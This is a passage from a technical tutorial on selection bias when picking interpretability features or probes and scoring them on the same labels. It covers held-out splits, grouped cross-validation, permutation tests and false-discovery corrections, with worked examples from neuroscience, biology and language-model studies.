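Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans, which contain roughly 100,000 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue). *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for selecting data and then analysing the selection with the same dataset, when the selection could influence the result.

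Their main example used scans of people looking at pictures of objects. Participants judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy.

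They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. Training and testing on separate runs hadn't prevented this, because they had used both sets of runs to select the voxels. When they selected the voxels using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75%, still significantly above chance. The finding about object type was therefore real but exaggerated, and the finding about the task was an artefact, but nobody could have told this from the original accuracies alone.

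Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 didn't give enough information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that those 57 papers were wrong. In some, the main claim may not have depended on the affected analysis, and the distortion may have been small.

### How much selection adds in practice

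Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the inflation on six public datasets and two synthetic ones, using three types of classifier and five random splits of each dataset into 75% training and 25% test examples. Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of pure noise to each dataset, then kept the 25 columns most strongly related to the label. One version of the procedure chose the columns using only the training labels, and the other, otherwise identical, used all the labels.

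Using all the labels raised the test AUROC by 0.019 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.034. The average hides large differences:

| Dataset | Examples | Original columns | Added AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, small | 250 | 20 | 0.051 |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.049 |
| Synthetic, many columns | 800 | 150 | 0.032 |
| 1996 election survey | 944 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 0.007 |
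| Affairs survey | 6,366 | 8 | 0.004 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,797 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.000 |

Sharma attributes part of the variation to ceiling effects, since a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 can improve very little. Iris seems to contradict this, because its AUROC was 0.991 before the noise was added. But Iris has only four columns of its own, so at least 21 of the 25 selected columns had to be noise, which gave lucky choices more opportunity to raise the score. The affairs survey, with an AUROC of 0.703, could have improved much more, but chance had little influence because there were 6,366 examples.

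The average of 0.019 comes from a mild case of selection bias compared with a search over SAE features. The benchmark had a few hundred candidates instead of thousands, and it kept 25 columns instead of only the highest-scoring one. Its classifiers also learned only from training examples, so the test labels influenced only the choice of columns. When a search scores the winning feature on the same labels used to select it, the reported score includes the full bias.

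Medical imaging datasets come closer to an SAE search in their ratio of features to examples. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) used ten of them to compare selecting features before cross-validation, which is incorrect, with selecting them within each training fold. Selecting first raised the AUROC on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.15. The smallest increase was on a dataset of 260 patients with 264 measurements each. On one of 100 patients with 7,105 measurements each, selecting first raised the AUROC from 0.85 to a perfect 1.00. Even the 0.85 may be a little high, because the paper reports the best of many models for both procedures.

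Becker and colleagues found less inflation where the signal was stronger. Selecting on all the patients inflated the result by 8% to 9% for death within six months, where the scans gave a corrected AUROC of 0.815, and by 14% to 27% for death within a year, where the corrected AUROC was only 0.593. This fits the shrinkage model, although with 60 patients neither estimate is precise.

Bias can accumulate when selection is repeated on the same small set. In a pre-registered experiment, Hu and Tang ran loops that selected among rewrites over successive generations. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

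### Related errors

Several other errors also produce scores that are too high, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most similar problem is overfitting a linear probe. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe selection as a special case of weighting, in which every weight is 0 or 1. A probe's weights can take any value, so it can fit noise much more closely. A linear probe can almost always separate up to 257 examples with 256 activations each perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe on the neutrino model's vectors could therefore score 1.00 on 100 randomly labelled events, while the best of 1,024 independent noise features would score 0.69 on average.

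Confounded labels are a separate problem from selection bias. A feature that only tracks the move number in Othello will separate stable squares from unstable ones in new games too. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text by AUROC. Adding particular tokens was enough to activate 95 of them, and a language model searching for counterexamples classified the other five as confounds too. More labels of the same kind would have reduced any selection bias but not the confounding.

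A confound can push a result below chance, which selection bias doesn't do. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe an experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the brain signal depends only on whether a trial comes first or second. If a run with A first is held out for testing, the classifier trains on one run with A first and two with B first. It learns to label first trials B and second trials A, so it misclassifies both trials in the held-out run. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

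Test examples can also leak into the training set, for instance as duplicates. Sharma tested this by copying a random 20% of the test examples into the training set, which raised the AUROC by 0.015 on average. Random forests, which can memorise individual examples, gained the most from duplicates (0.026) but the least from selecting features using all the labels (0.007). Logistic regression gained the least from duplicates (0.007) and the most from selecting features using all the labels (0.025). So the two errors work differently, even though people often call both data leakage.

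Multiple testing is easily confused with selection bias because both get worse as the number of candidates grows. A multiple-testing correction addresses whether a feature is related to the label at all, while selection bias makes the relationship look stronger than it is, even when the relationship is real. For example, the correction in *VFUSE* limits false positives among the reported features but doesn't lower their AUROCs.

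Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this bias with a simulated brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region correctly by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. They then compared A with B inside the region using the same data. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs found a difference in 20 of 100. Some voxels at the edge of the region had been included only because chance had raised their response to A.

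## Scoring the chosen feature on held-out labels

The most direct remedy for selection bias is to grade the chosen feature on labels that played no part in choosing it. The researcher divides the labelled examples into a selection split and a held-out split, then works in this order:

1. On the selection split, choose the feature, its location, its orientation and, for a detector, the threshold.
2. Freeze those choices.
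3. Compute the score once on the held-out split and report it, whatever it is.

Anything else that the researcher picks by comparing scores, such as a pooling rule or a minimum firing rate, also belongs in step 1.

### Why the new score is unbiased

The held-out labels had no influence on the choice, so for them the winner is like any feature fixed in advance. In the earlier notation, whichever feature $\hat\jmath$ wins on the selection split,

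$$E\big[\hat{A}^{\text{held-out}}_{\hat\jmath} \,\big|\, \hat\jmath\,\big] = A_{\hat\jmath}.$$

In the earlier example with two features, the winner's held-out scores would average 0.79, the same as its true AUROC, instead of 0.815.

A single held-out score can still be too high or too low, but DeLong's interval and the bootstrap now apply.

If a mediocre feature is chosen by luck, scoring it on held-out labels gives an unbiased estimate of how well it separates the classes but doesn't find a better feature. Held-out scoring also can't detect a confound present in both splits.

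### Dividing 200 examples

Holding out labels for scoring leaves fewer for choosing the feature, because no label can be used for both. Suppose we have 100 positives, 100 negatives and the shrinkage model's dictionary of 16,384 features, whose true AUROCs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Examples for choosing | Examples for grading | Chosen feature's average true AUROC | 95% interval around its held-out score |
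|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0.60 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.63 | ±0.11 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.64 | ±0.15 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.65 | none |

Choosing the feature on 100 examples instead of all 200 lowers the chosen feature's true AUROC by only about 0.02. Choosing on 150 recovers about half of that loss, but it leaves only 50 examples for scoring, which makes the interval 40% wider.

Choosing a feature with too few examples can be worse than this table suggests. If one feature has a true AUROC of 0.85 and the rest are noise, a search with 50 selection examples picks the good feature roughly 70% of the time and a noise feature otherwise. With 100 selection examples, it picks the good feature more than 99% of the time. An even split between selection and scoring is therefore a sensible default when there are 200 examples in total.

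If one class is rare, its examples need to be divided most carefully. With 20 positives among the 200 examples, an even split puts 10 in each half, and the interval around a score near 0.5 is about ±0.19. Dividing each class separately is worthwhile because a purely random split could easily put 13 positives in one half and 7 in the other.

Picking a feature from its written description, without looking at any of the labels, also leaves all 200 for scoring it.

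### Repeating the search inside each fold

Cross-validation uses every example for scoring. With five folds, the researcher divides the 200 examples into five groups of 40. In each round, the researcher runs the entire search on 160 examples and scores the chosen feature on the other 40. The result is the average of the five scores. The search has to start again in every round, because choosing the feature once on all 200 examples and then cross-validating would repeat the mistake that Ambroise and McLachlan found in gene studies.

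Repeating the search takes little time, because scoring a column only means ranking its values. The harder part is interpreting the result. Suppose the five rounds go like this:

| Round | Winner on 160 examples | Its AUROC on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 12 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Feature 12 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Feature 88 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Feature 12 | 0.82 |
| 5 | Feature 301 | 0.61 |

The average, 0.746, estimates how well this kind of search does with 160 labelled examples. It is useful for comparing two dictionaries or deciding whether a search is worth running, but it isn't the score of any one feature. Someone who wants to name Feature 12 needs that feature's own score on examples that weren't used to choose it.

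It helps to publish the feature chosen in each round along with the average score, because the choice can change from round to round as much as the measurements did in the brain-scan study by Becker and colleagues.

If the same feature wins all five rounds, the average is close to the feature's score on the full dataset, because the five held-out groups together make up all the data. On average over many datasets, cross-validation is still an unbiased estimate of how well features chosen from 160 examples score on new data, but here it adds almost nothing to the full-data score except that the choice of feature was stable. A separate held-out split would provide new evidence about the feature.

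### Five splits for the neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues didn't have to economise on labels, because a simulation supplied a million events. They divided the events into five sets with none in common:

| Share of events | Use |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the SAE |
| 10% | Checking reconstruction and choosing the SAE's settings |
| 7% | Finding candidate features |
| 6% | Scoring those candidates |
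| 2% | Testing what happens when a feature's activation changes |

The researchers first used concept labels on the third set, which had 69,632 events, to rank all 1,024 features for each concept. A main candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and had to hold up in comparisons of matched events. They then scored the main candidates on the fourth set, which had 59,648 events, without choosing features again or adjusting any threshold.

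Feature 640, which tracks bright, clean events, had an AUROC of 0.913 on the discovery events and 0.911 on the test events. Feature 195, which tracks events dominated by low-quality pulses, rose from 0.832 to 0.840. This rise is not surprising, because selection bias is an average effect and chance can move any single score up or down.

To judge whether changes this small are noise, we need the number of events in each class. The paper doesn't give these numbers, but we can work out upper limits from its other figures. Among the 1% of events with the highest activations on Feature 640, clean events are 15.4 times as common as in the whole discovery set. Their share of that 1% can't exceed 100%, so clean events make up at most 6.5% of the set, or about 4,500 events. By the same reasoning, at most about 3,700 events are dominated by low-quality pulses.

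If each class had 3,000 events, the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 0.006 for Feature 640 and 0.007 for Feature 195. The fall of 0.002 and the rise of 0.008 are both about what chance would produce. The highest score among 1,024 features unrelated to the labels would average only 0.52.

The size of the dataset is only part of the explanation. Both features also beat their runners-up, which scored 0.698 and 0.661, by at least 0.17. Chance had almost no effect on which feature came first, so there was almost no selection bias to remove. With only 50 events per class, Feature 640 would probably still have won, and its score would have been much less precise but not much more biased.

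Researchers still need the held-out split, even though the scores here are nearly identical. The scores would differ much more in a search with few labels and no clearly best feature, and researchers can't be sure beforehand which kind of search they will have.

### A fall that selection didn't cause

A large gap between a full-data score and a held-out score can also have nothing to do with selection. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. A natural language autoencoder includes a language model that writes a short paragraph describing the activation vector at one token. Describing every token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a number that takes little compute to calculate and predicts which tokens are worth describing. A token counted as positive if its description mentioned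 the threat under investigation, such as an instruction an attacker had hidden in the text.

The researchers had 247 candidates: 13 signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, and 234 weighted pairs of signals. The search works the same way as a search over SAE features. For each of four datasets, they picked the candidate whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 on average across models, in either direction. They then ran five-fold cross-validation, choosing the candidate and its direction again in every fold.

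| Dataset | All data, pooled | Held out, pooled | Held out, within transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.7540 | 0.7540 | 0.7613 |
| Taboo organisms | 0.7496 | 0.7497 | 0.7752 |
| Tensor Trust | 0.6824 | 0.6824 | 0.5669 |
| Liars' Bench | 0.7216 | 0.7205 | 0.5407 |

The pooled score falls by at most 0.0011 between the full data and the held-out data, which rules out severe selection bias. However, the held-out pooled scores are in an appendix, and the main text of the paper gives only the full-data pooled score and the held-out score within transcripts. Comparing those two makes selection bias look severe on Tensor Trust (0.682 to 0.567) and Liars' Bench (0.722 to 0.541), and absent on the other datasets.

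The rest of the gap comes from averaging. A pooled AUROC compares positive and negative tokens from any transcripts, while the other figure compares tokens only within a transcript and then averages over transcripts. For example, if one ten-token transcript has eight positives and another has two, a signal that is 2 on every token of the first and 1 on every token of the second has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC within each transcript is 0.5, because all its values there are tied.

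The lower figures are the relevant ones for the researchers' purpose, because an auditor has to decide which tokens to read within a transcript. The weakness on Tensor Trust and Liars' Bench is therefore real, but a larger selection split wouldn't fix it.

The stable pooled scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The same pair of signals was chosen in every fold on three of the datasets and in four of the five folds on Liars' Bench, the only dataset where the score visibly fell. Because the choice changed so little, the cross-validated scores had to be close to the full-data ones. Still, the selection bias was probably small, since there were only 247 candidates and thousands of labelled tokens.

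### Choosing on 600 texts and scoring on 1,200

Xiao and Wilson tested whether SAE features detect labels such as a text's emotion or topic. For each task, they trained SAEs on 2,400 texts, used another 600 to choose one feature and its sign per class, and scored the chosen features on a further 1,200. They removed duplicates across the three sets, including texts that became identical once cut to 128 tokens.

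The 600 selection texts would have been a poor basis for the final scores. The emotion task has six equally common classes, so each search had 100 positives and 500 negatives. In the baseline search of the model's own activations (about 1,000 coordinates, with either sign allowed), the best coordinate would have averaged about 0.61 on these texts even if no coordinate were related to emotion.

The chosen coordinates averaged between 0.565 and 0.596 on the scoring texts in the three language models. Unrelated coordinates average 0.5 on these texts, and one class's score has a null standard deviation of 0.022, so even 0.565 probably reflects a real but weak relationship. The same scores on the selection texts would have been indistinguishable from noise.

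Some of the SAE results were no better than chance. On film reviews, one SAE's chosen features had an average AUROC of 0.4895, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, even though the researchers had picked the sign that worked better on the selection texts. Taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC on the scoring texts would have hidden this failure.

Using twice as many texts for scoring as for selection made sense here because the aim was to compare ways of training SAEs, and most of the differences were below 0.01. A slightly worse choice of feature affects every method, but an imprecise score hides differences that small.

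### Leaving out one image at a time

Some procedures hold out data but still use the same data to choose features and to score them. Agate searched for features that separate two readings of an ambiguous picture, with only 33 to 54 unambiguous control images in each group. It required a leave-one-out AUROC of at least 0.85, meaning that a feature still separated the two classes whichever image Agate left out.

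Leave-one-out scoring is useful for a model trained on examples, because it tests the model on an example left out of training. A single SAE feature isn't trained on the control images, so leaving one out gives nearly the same AUROC, calculated on nearly the same images.

The effect is easy to bound. Let $A$ be the feature's AUROC on all the images, and let $a_i$ be the share of negatives that positive image $i$ beats, with ties counting half. Removing that image from the $n_1$ positives lowers the AUROC by

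$$A - A_{(-i)} = \frac{a_i - A}{n_1 - 1} \le \frac{1-A}{n_1-1}.$$

With 26 ducks and 27 rabbits, a feature that scores 0.86 on all the images still scores at least 0.854 when any one image is left out. Any feature that scores above 0.856 on the full set will pass the filter. The filter is therefore almost the same as a cutoff of 0.85 on the full set, and it uses every image both to choose the features and to score them.

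Agate then ranked the remaining features by how well they distinguished the control images from 10,000 random image patches, and kept up to 15 per reading. The final features had a median leave-one-out AUROC of at least 0.997 in every group. Agate had selected these features for their high scores on the same images, so the medians are probably too high.

However, chance alone is unlikely to explain these scores. If none of the 65,536 features had tied values or any relation to the label, fewer than one on average would reach 0.85 in the duck–rabbit group. In the smallest group, with 25 images of one reading and 8 of the other, about a hundred would reach 0.85, but scores near 0.997 would still be very rare. Most of the chosen features probably do separate the two sets of images. We can't tell from the scores whether a typical chosen feature's true AUROC is 0.99 or 0.93, because a search through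 many good features favours those that happened to do best on these few images.

A small change would give a fair score for the search. For each of the 26 × 27 = 702 pairs of one duck and one rabbit, the search would choose a feature using only the other 51 images. The pair would score 1 if that feature is higher on the duck than on the rabbit, half a point for a tie, and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is an AUROC in which no feature is scored on images used to choose it.

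### Held-out scores that guide later choices

A held-out split stops being held out once its scores influence a choice. Kantamneni and colleagues were careful about this when they tested whether SAEs help build better probes. For each of 113 tasks, they selected features on training data, picked the method with the best validation AUROC, and reported its test AUROC. They warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test AUROC could make SAEs look better than they are.

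They did use test scores earlier, to choose among many SAEs. They averaged each SAE's test AUROC over all 113 tasks, and on that basis kept the SAEs with the most active features at three dictionary sizes. The resulting bias is probably tiny, because they compared broad settings over many tasks, with an average of 1,945 test examples each. It also favours the SAEs, which still failed to improve on ordinary probes, so it doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion.

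The choice of layer and token position often depends on held-out scores too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, holding out each of 17 datasets in turn for testing. To compare four language models, it chose the layer and token position with the best held-out accuracy for each model, then reported held-out AUROC. The test dataset therefore affected where each probe read the activations, though not the probe's weights.

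The results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, illustrate how much such choices can add to accuracy. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and position. The best single combination averaged 81.4% accuracy over the 17 datasets. Choosing the best combination for each dataset would raise the average to 85.8%. Most of these datasets have at least a thousand prompts, so the increase isn't mainly noise, and the best position really does differ between datasets. But someone with a new, unlabelled dataset couldn't tell which position works best for it, and so couldn't achieve 85.8%.

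Fomin chose only one combination of layer and position per model, a much milder selection, and the bias it introduces works against the paper's main claim that probes do much worse on unfamiliar datasets. Choosing the layer and position within each round, using only the 16 training datasets, would remove the remaining bias.

Reusing a held-out split matters more when the split is small. Suppose a researcher tries ten pooling rules on 50 held-out examples per class. All ten have a true AUROC of 0.85, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 because they pool the same feature. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.87 on average. This inflation of 0.02 is as large as many differences that papers report.

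Another common form of reuse occurs when the top feature does badly on the held-out split, so the researcher tries the second, then the third, and reports the first good score. It is better to decide beforehand to score the top five features on the held-out split and then publish all five scores, so that readers can allow for the best one having been picked from five.

Sometimes the only solution is more labels, which can run out. Xiao and Wilson wanted a follow-up test to use texts that no earlier experiment had used, but one of the emotion classes didn't have enough. Before computing any scores, they changed the sampling plan and recorded the change.

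### Keeping related examples together

All of this assumes that the held-out examples are independent of the selection examples. Suppose 200 passages come from ten French and ten English documents, ten from each document. Some features track a document's topic and have about the same activation on all ten of its passages, so the search has only 20 independent examples for them. With ten examples per class, the best of 16,384 unrelated features scores about 0.96 on average.

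A random split of the passages wouldn't expose the problem. It would put passages from nearly every document on both sides, so the chosen feature would score about 0.96 on the held-out passages too, despite having nothing to do with French. If the researcher chose the feature on ten documents and scored it on the other ten, its held-out score would average 0.5.

The remedy is to put each group of related examples entirely on one side of the split. A group is a game for OthelloGPT and a transcript for Torrielli and colleagues, who also aligned the folds across language models so that they never used the same transcript to choose a candidate for one model and grade it for another. They also resampled whole transcripts to compute their intervals.

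In biology the groups are often families of proteins. Related proteins have similar sequences and tend to have similar structures and functions, so a classifier can do well by recognising a family it has already seen. *VFUSE* measured this effect on 275 pairs of proteins, each with one labelled virulent and one labelled benign. It clustered the proteins by sequence similarity, then compared random folds with folds that kept each cluster together. The best probe's AUROC was 0.877 with random folds and 0.817 with whole clusters held out.

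That probe used all the SAE features together, so the fall isn't the bias from choosing a single feature. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the standard deviation between folds was 0.102 with clusters, which is larger than the fall, compared with 0.025 with random folds. The direction is more convincing, because holding out clusters lowered the AUROC in 13 of 14 combinations of model, layer, dataset and type of probe, and left it unchanged in the other.

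*VFUSE* describes no held-out split for its single features, the best of which scored 0.819. If the proteins were independent, the best of 12,288 features unrelated to the label would score only about 0.60 on average, so the chosen feature probably does have a real relationship to the label. But many of the proteins are related, which makes it harder to say how well the feature would score on a new protein family.

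The gap can be larger when each group is a whole dataset. In Fomin's study, ordinary cross-validation on Llama-3.1-8B gave an AUROC of 0.996, but holding out one dataset at a time gave 0.912. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can get most labels right by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the source dataset from SAE features with 96.6% accuracy.

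Fomin also examined the 50 SAE features with the largest weights in a probe. For 14 of them, leaving out a single dataset cut the weight by more than half or reversed its sign. The count would be 7 if features had to keep at least 30% of their weight, and 28 if they had to keep at least 70%. Still, a similar check would suit a single chosen feature. Recalculating its AUROC with each dataset left out in turn would show whether one dataset accounts for most of it.

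About 10.5% of Fomin's prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, and all of these copies were harmless. Holding out a whole dataset still leaves copies of some of its prompts in the training data, so the score of 0.912 may be slightly too high.

How broad the groups should be depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If a detector will only receive more prompts from the same 17 sources, the AUROC of 0.996 is a fair estimate of its performance. For prompts from a new source, 0.912 is closer. To estimate performance on a new kind of attack, Fomin held out all the datasets in the same category together, which lowered the AUROC by a further 0.028.

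Broader groups are also fewer, which makes the estimate less certain. Torrielli and colleagues grouped the data by language model, chose a candidate on all but one model, and tested it on the remaining one. On OpenPromptInjection, the average AUROC within transcripts was 0.802, so the choice transferred well. On Liars' Bench it was 0.470, worse than ranking tokens at random, but that dataset covers only two models, so each candidate was chosen using only one.

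## Permutation tests and corrections for many comparisons

With only 10 positives and 10 negatives, an even split leaves five of each for choosing a feature and five of each for evaluating it, which is too few for either. The alternative is to choose the feature using all 20 examples and then calculate a correction for the selection bias.

Most of these corrections test only whether a feature is related to the label at all. Papers often print a corrected p-value beside the top-scoring feature's AUROC, which can wrongly suggest that the AUROC has been corrected too.

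### Shuffling the labels

The maximum-score permutation test measures how high the best score goes when the labels mean nothing:

1. Run the search and record the best score, $M$.
2. Shuffle the labels across the examples, leaving the activations where they are.
3. Rescore every feature, or every feature-location pair, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say $B$ = 1,000.
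5. Compare $M$ with the recorded maxima $M_1, \dots, M_B$.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge M\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles. As Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, this means a permutation p-value can never be zero.

Step 3 has to repeat every choice that depended on the labels. If the search picked each feature's orientation or tried several pooling rules, each shuffled run must do the same.

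The miniature table of French passages is small enough to try all 20 ways of labelling three of the six passages French. Feature 2 had the highest AUROC, 0.78. It scores at least that much under 4 of the 20 labellings, so its p-value would be 0.20 if someone had picked it in advance. The best of the three features scores at least 0.78 under 10 of the 20, so the p-value that accounts for the search is 0.50.

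The test takes little compute for AUROC, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the ranks of the activations. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for finding features of nucleotide sequences associated with a label, ranks each feature's values once, then computes every feature's rank sum under 100,000 shuffles with a single matrix product.

### Correlated features and rare features

In each round, every feature gets the same shuffled labels, so correlated features stay correlated. The earlier example had 16,384 features unrelated to the classes, 50 examples per class, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores. In that example, the best score exceeds about 0.73 in 5% of shuffles, compared with 0.76 for independent features. Shuffling the labels separately for each feature would destroy the correlations and give a threshold of 0.76 in both cases, which is needlessly strict for correlated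 features.

At least one feature's score exceeds a threshold exactly when the highest score does. A threshold that the highest score exceeds in 5% of shuffles therefore limits the chance of any false positive to 5% when no feature is related to the label. If some features are related to it, this guarantee extends to the others only under further conditions, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) note in *Measurement Under Selection*.

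Using AUROC as the recorded score puts rare features at a disadvantage. A feature that fires on 20 of the 100 examples, all of them positives, has an AUROC of 0.70. That is below the 0.76 threshold, yet all 20 would be positives by chance less than once in ten million tries. Winkler and colleagues advise choosing a statistic whose null distribution is the same for every test, and AUROC doesn't meet that condition when examples are tied at zero. *SeqMaestro* avoids the problem by converting each feature's score to a p-value and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

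### Shuffling whole groups

Shuffling assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the labels are irrelevant, rearranging them leaves the data just as probable. This assumption fails when examples are related, as passages from the same document are. In the earlier case of 200 passages from 20 documents, the best of 16,384 topic-tracking features scored about 0.96 by chance. Shuffling the labels of individual passages would produce best scores of only about 0.66, so a meaningless feature would appear highly significant. Shuffling the labels of whole documents produces best scores of about 0.96, so the feature no longer appears significant.

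Brain-imaging researchers have the same difficulty with successive scans of one person. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that scans close together in time aren't exchangeable, so a group study has to exchange whole subjects. If every group contains both classes, as with matched pairs, the researcher can shuffle labels within each group.

Shuffling by group can leave very few labellings. Three French and three English documents allow only 20, so the p-value can't be below 0.05, however many passages each document contains.

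### The steering-grid study

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran a version of this test in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a paper mainly about how adding a feature's direction to a model's activations changes the model's output. To find features worth testing, they gave Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. They collected 100 answers to each prompt and averaged the activation of each of about 32,000 SAE features over each answer.

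The test compared 1,994 practical answers with the 1,633 introspective answers that used any of eight words for mental or philosophical categories. The test statistic was the largest difference in mean activation between the two groups, over all features. It was 31.55 for the real groups. In 200 random divisions of the answers, it averaged 1.43, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 3.34, and never reached 31.55. Counting the real division as one of the possibilities gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

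Raw differences aren't comparable between features, because a feature with large activations can produce a large difference by chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried dividing by the spread of differences across features, but random labels make that spread tiny, so the standardised maximum was larger for random labels than for real ones. Dividing each feature's difference by its own standard error would have avoided both problems.

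The feature with the difference of 31.55 was only 15th in the ranking the paper uses elsewhere. The top-ranked feature, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", had a difference of 11.87. This is still far above the usual range for random divisions, so the mismatch matters little.

A more serious weakness is that they shuffled individual answers rather than whole prompts, although each prompt supplied 100 answers. Suppose a feature averages 40 on the answers to one prompt and is zero on all the others. Shuffling individual answers into two pools of 2,000 splits those 100 answers between the pools, so the pool means typically differ by about 0.2. If each prompt's answers stay together, the means differ by 2. If whole prompts were shuffled, the null values would be larger and the evidence weaker than the published comparison suggests. The observed maximum was 22 times the null average, though, so it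 would probably still stand out.

They also checked whether the ranking was stable by resampling the answers with replacement 500 times and re-ranking the features each time. The top 12 features stayed in the top 50 every time, and the 95% interval for the top feature's rank was 1 to 2. The ranking evidently doesn't depend on a handful of answers. But every resample drew on the same 40 prompts, so the check can't show whether other prompts would have produced the same ranking.

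### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Two older corrections start from a separate p-value for each feature, usually from the Mann–Whitney test.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 16,384 features and a 5% rate, a feature needs a p-value of at most 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The expected number of false positives is then at most 0.05, whether or not the features are correlated. With 50 examples per class and no ties, a feature passes if its AUROC is at least about 0.77 or at most about 0.23.

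With 10 examples per class, no feature can pass, because even one that separates the classes perfectly has a two-sided p-value of 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. This strictness is justified, since there is roughly a 16% chance that at least one of 16,384 independent features unrelated to the classes would separate those 20 examples perfectly in one direction or the other.

Benjamini–Hochberg allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the features declared associated with the label, which is the false discovery rate (FDR). Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $r$ for which

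$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{m},$$

where $q$ is the FDR limit. Then declare the first $r$ features associated. For 16,384 features and $q$ = 0.05:

| Features declared | Largest p-value allowed | AUROC needed, 50 per class | AUROC needed, 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The first row is the same as Bonferroni. The third row shows why the rule works. About five of 16,384 unrelated features would have a p-value below 0.0003 by chance, so if 100 features have one that low, about 5% of them are probably false positives. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

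In *VFUSE*, a search for protein features linked to virulence, about 340 of 12,288 features passed at this level in one layer of the protein-design model RFdiffusion3, and about 70 passed in an earlier layer. On average, at most about 17 of the 340 should be false positives. However, the Mann–Whitney test assumes that the proteins are independent, and many of them are related, so the p-values are probably too small, which neither correction can fix.

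Repantis and colleagues compared several corrections on one small search. They tested which of ten yes/no properties of questions, such as whether the answer took several lookups, were associated with a language model's errors. On 80 questions, Benjamini–Hochberg selected two properties at $q$ = 0.05 and six at $q$ = 0.10, while the maximum-score permutation test selected three at the 5% level. A test that limits the chance of even one false positive doesn't usually select more properties than Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. It probably did here because five of the ten properties were combinations of the other five, and only the permutation test makes use of that overlap.

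### Knockoffs on 512 features

Knockoffs limit the FDR in another way, by giving every feature a synthetic rival. A knockoff is an artificial column that has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, but carries no information about the label beyond what the real features already contain. The researcher fits one model to the originals and knockoffs together and computes, for each feature,

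$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature adds nothing, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those above $t$ are there by luck. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

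*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, but estimating their correlations reliably takes more examples than features, so the study kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. That filter ignores the labels and so causes no selection bias, though it may discard rare features that track sentiment well. At $q$ = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features were below −0.158.

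The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being realistic. The study drew them from a normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the features, but SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. One selected feature fires on only 5.2% of the sentences, so a normal copy is a poor match for it. The true error rate could therefore differ from 10%, and the study doesn't test this on data where the features that truly matter are known.

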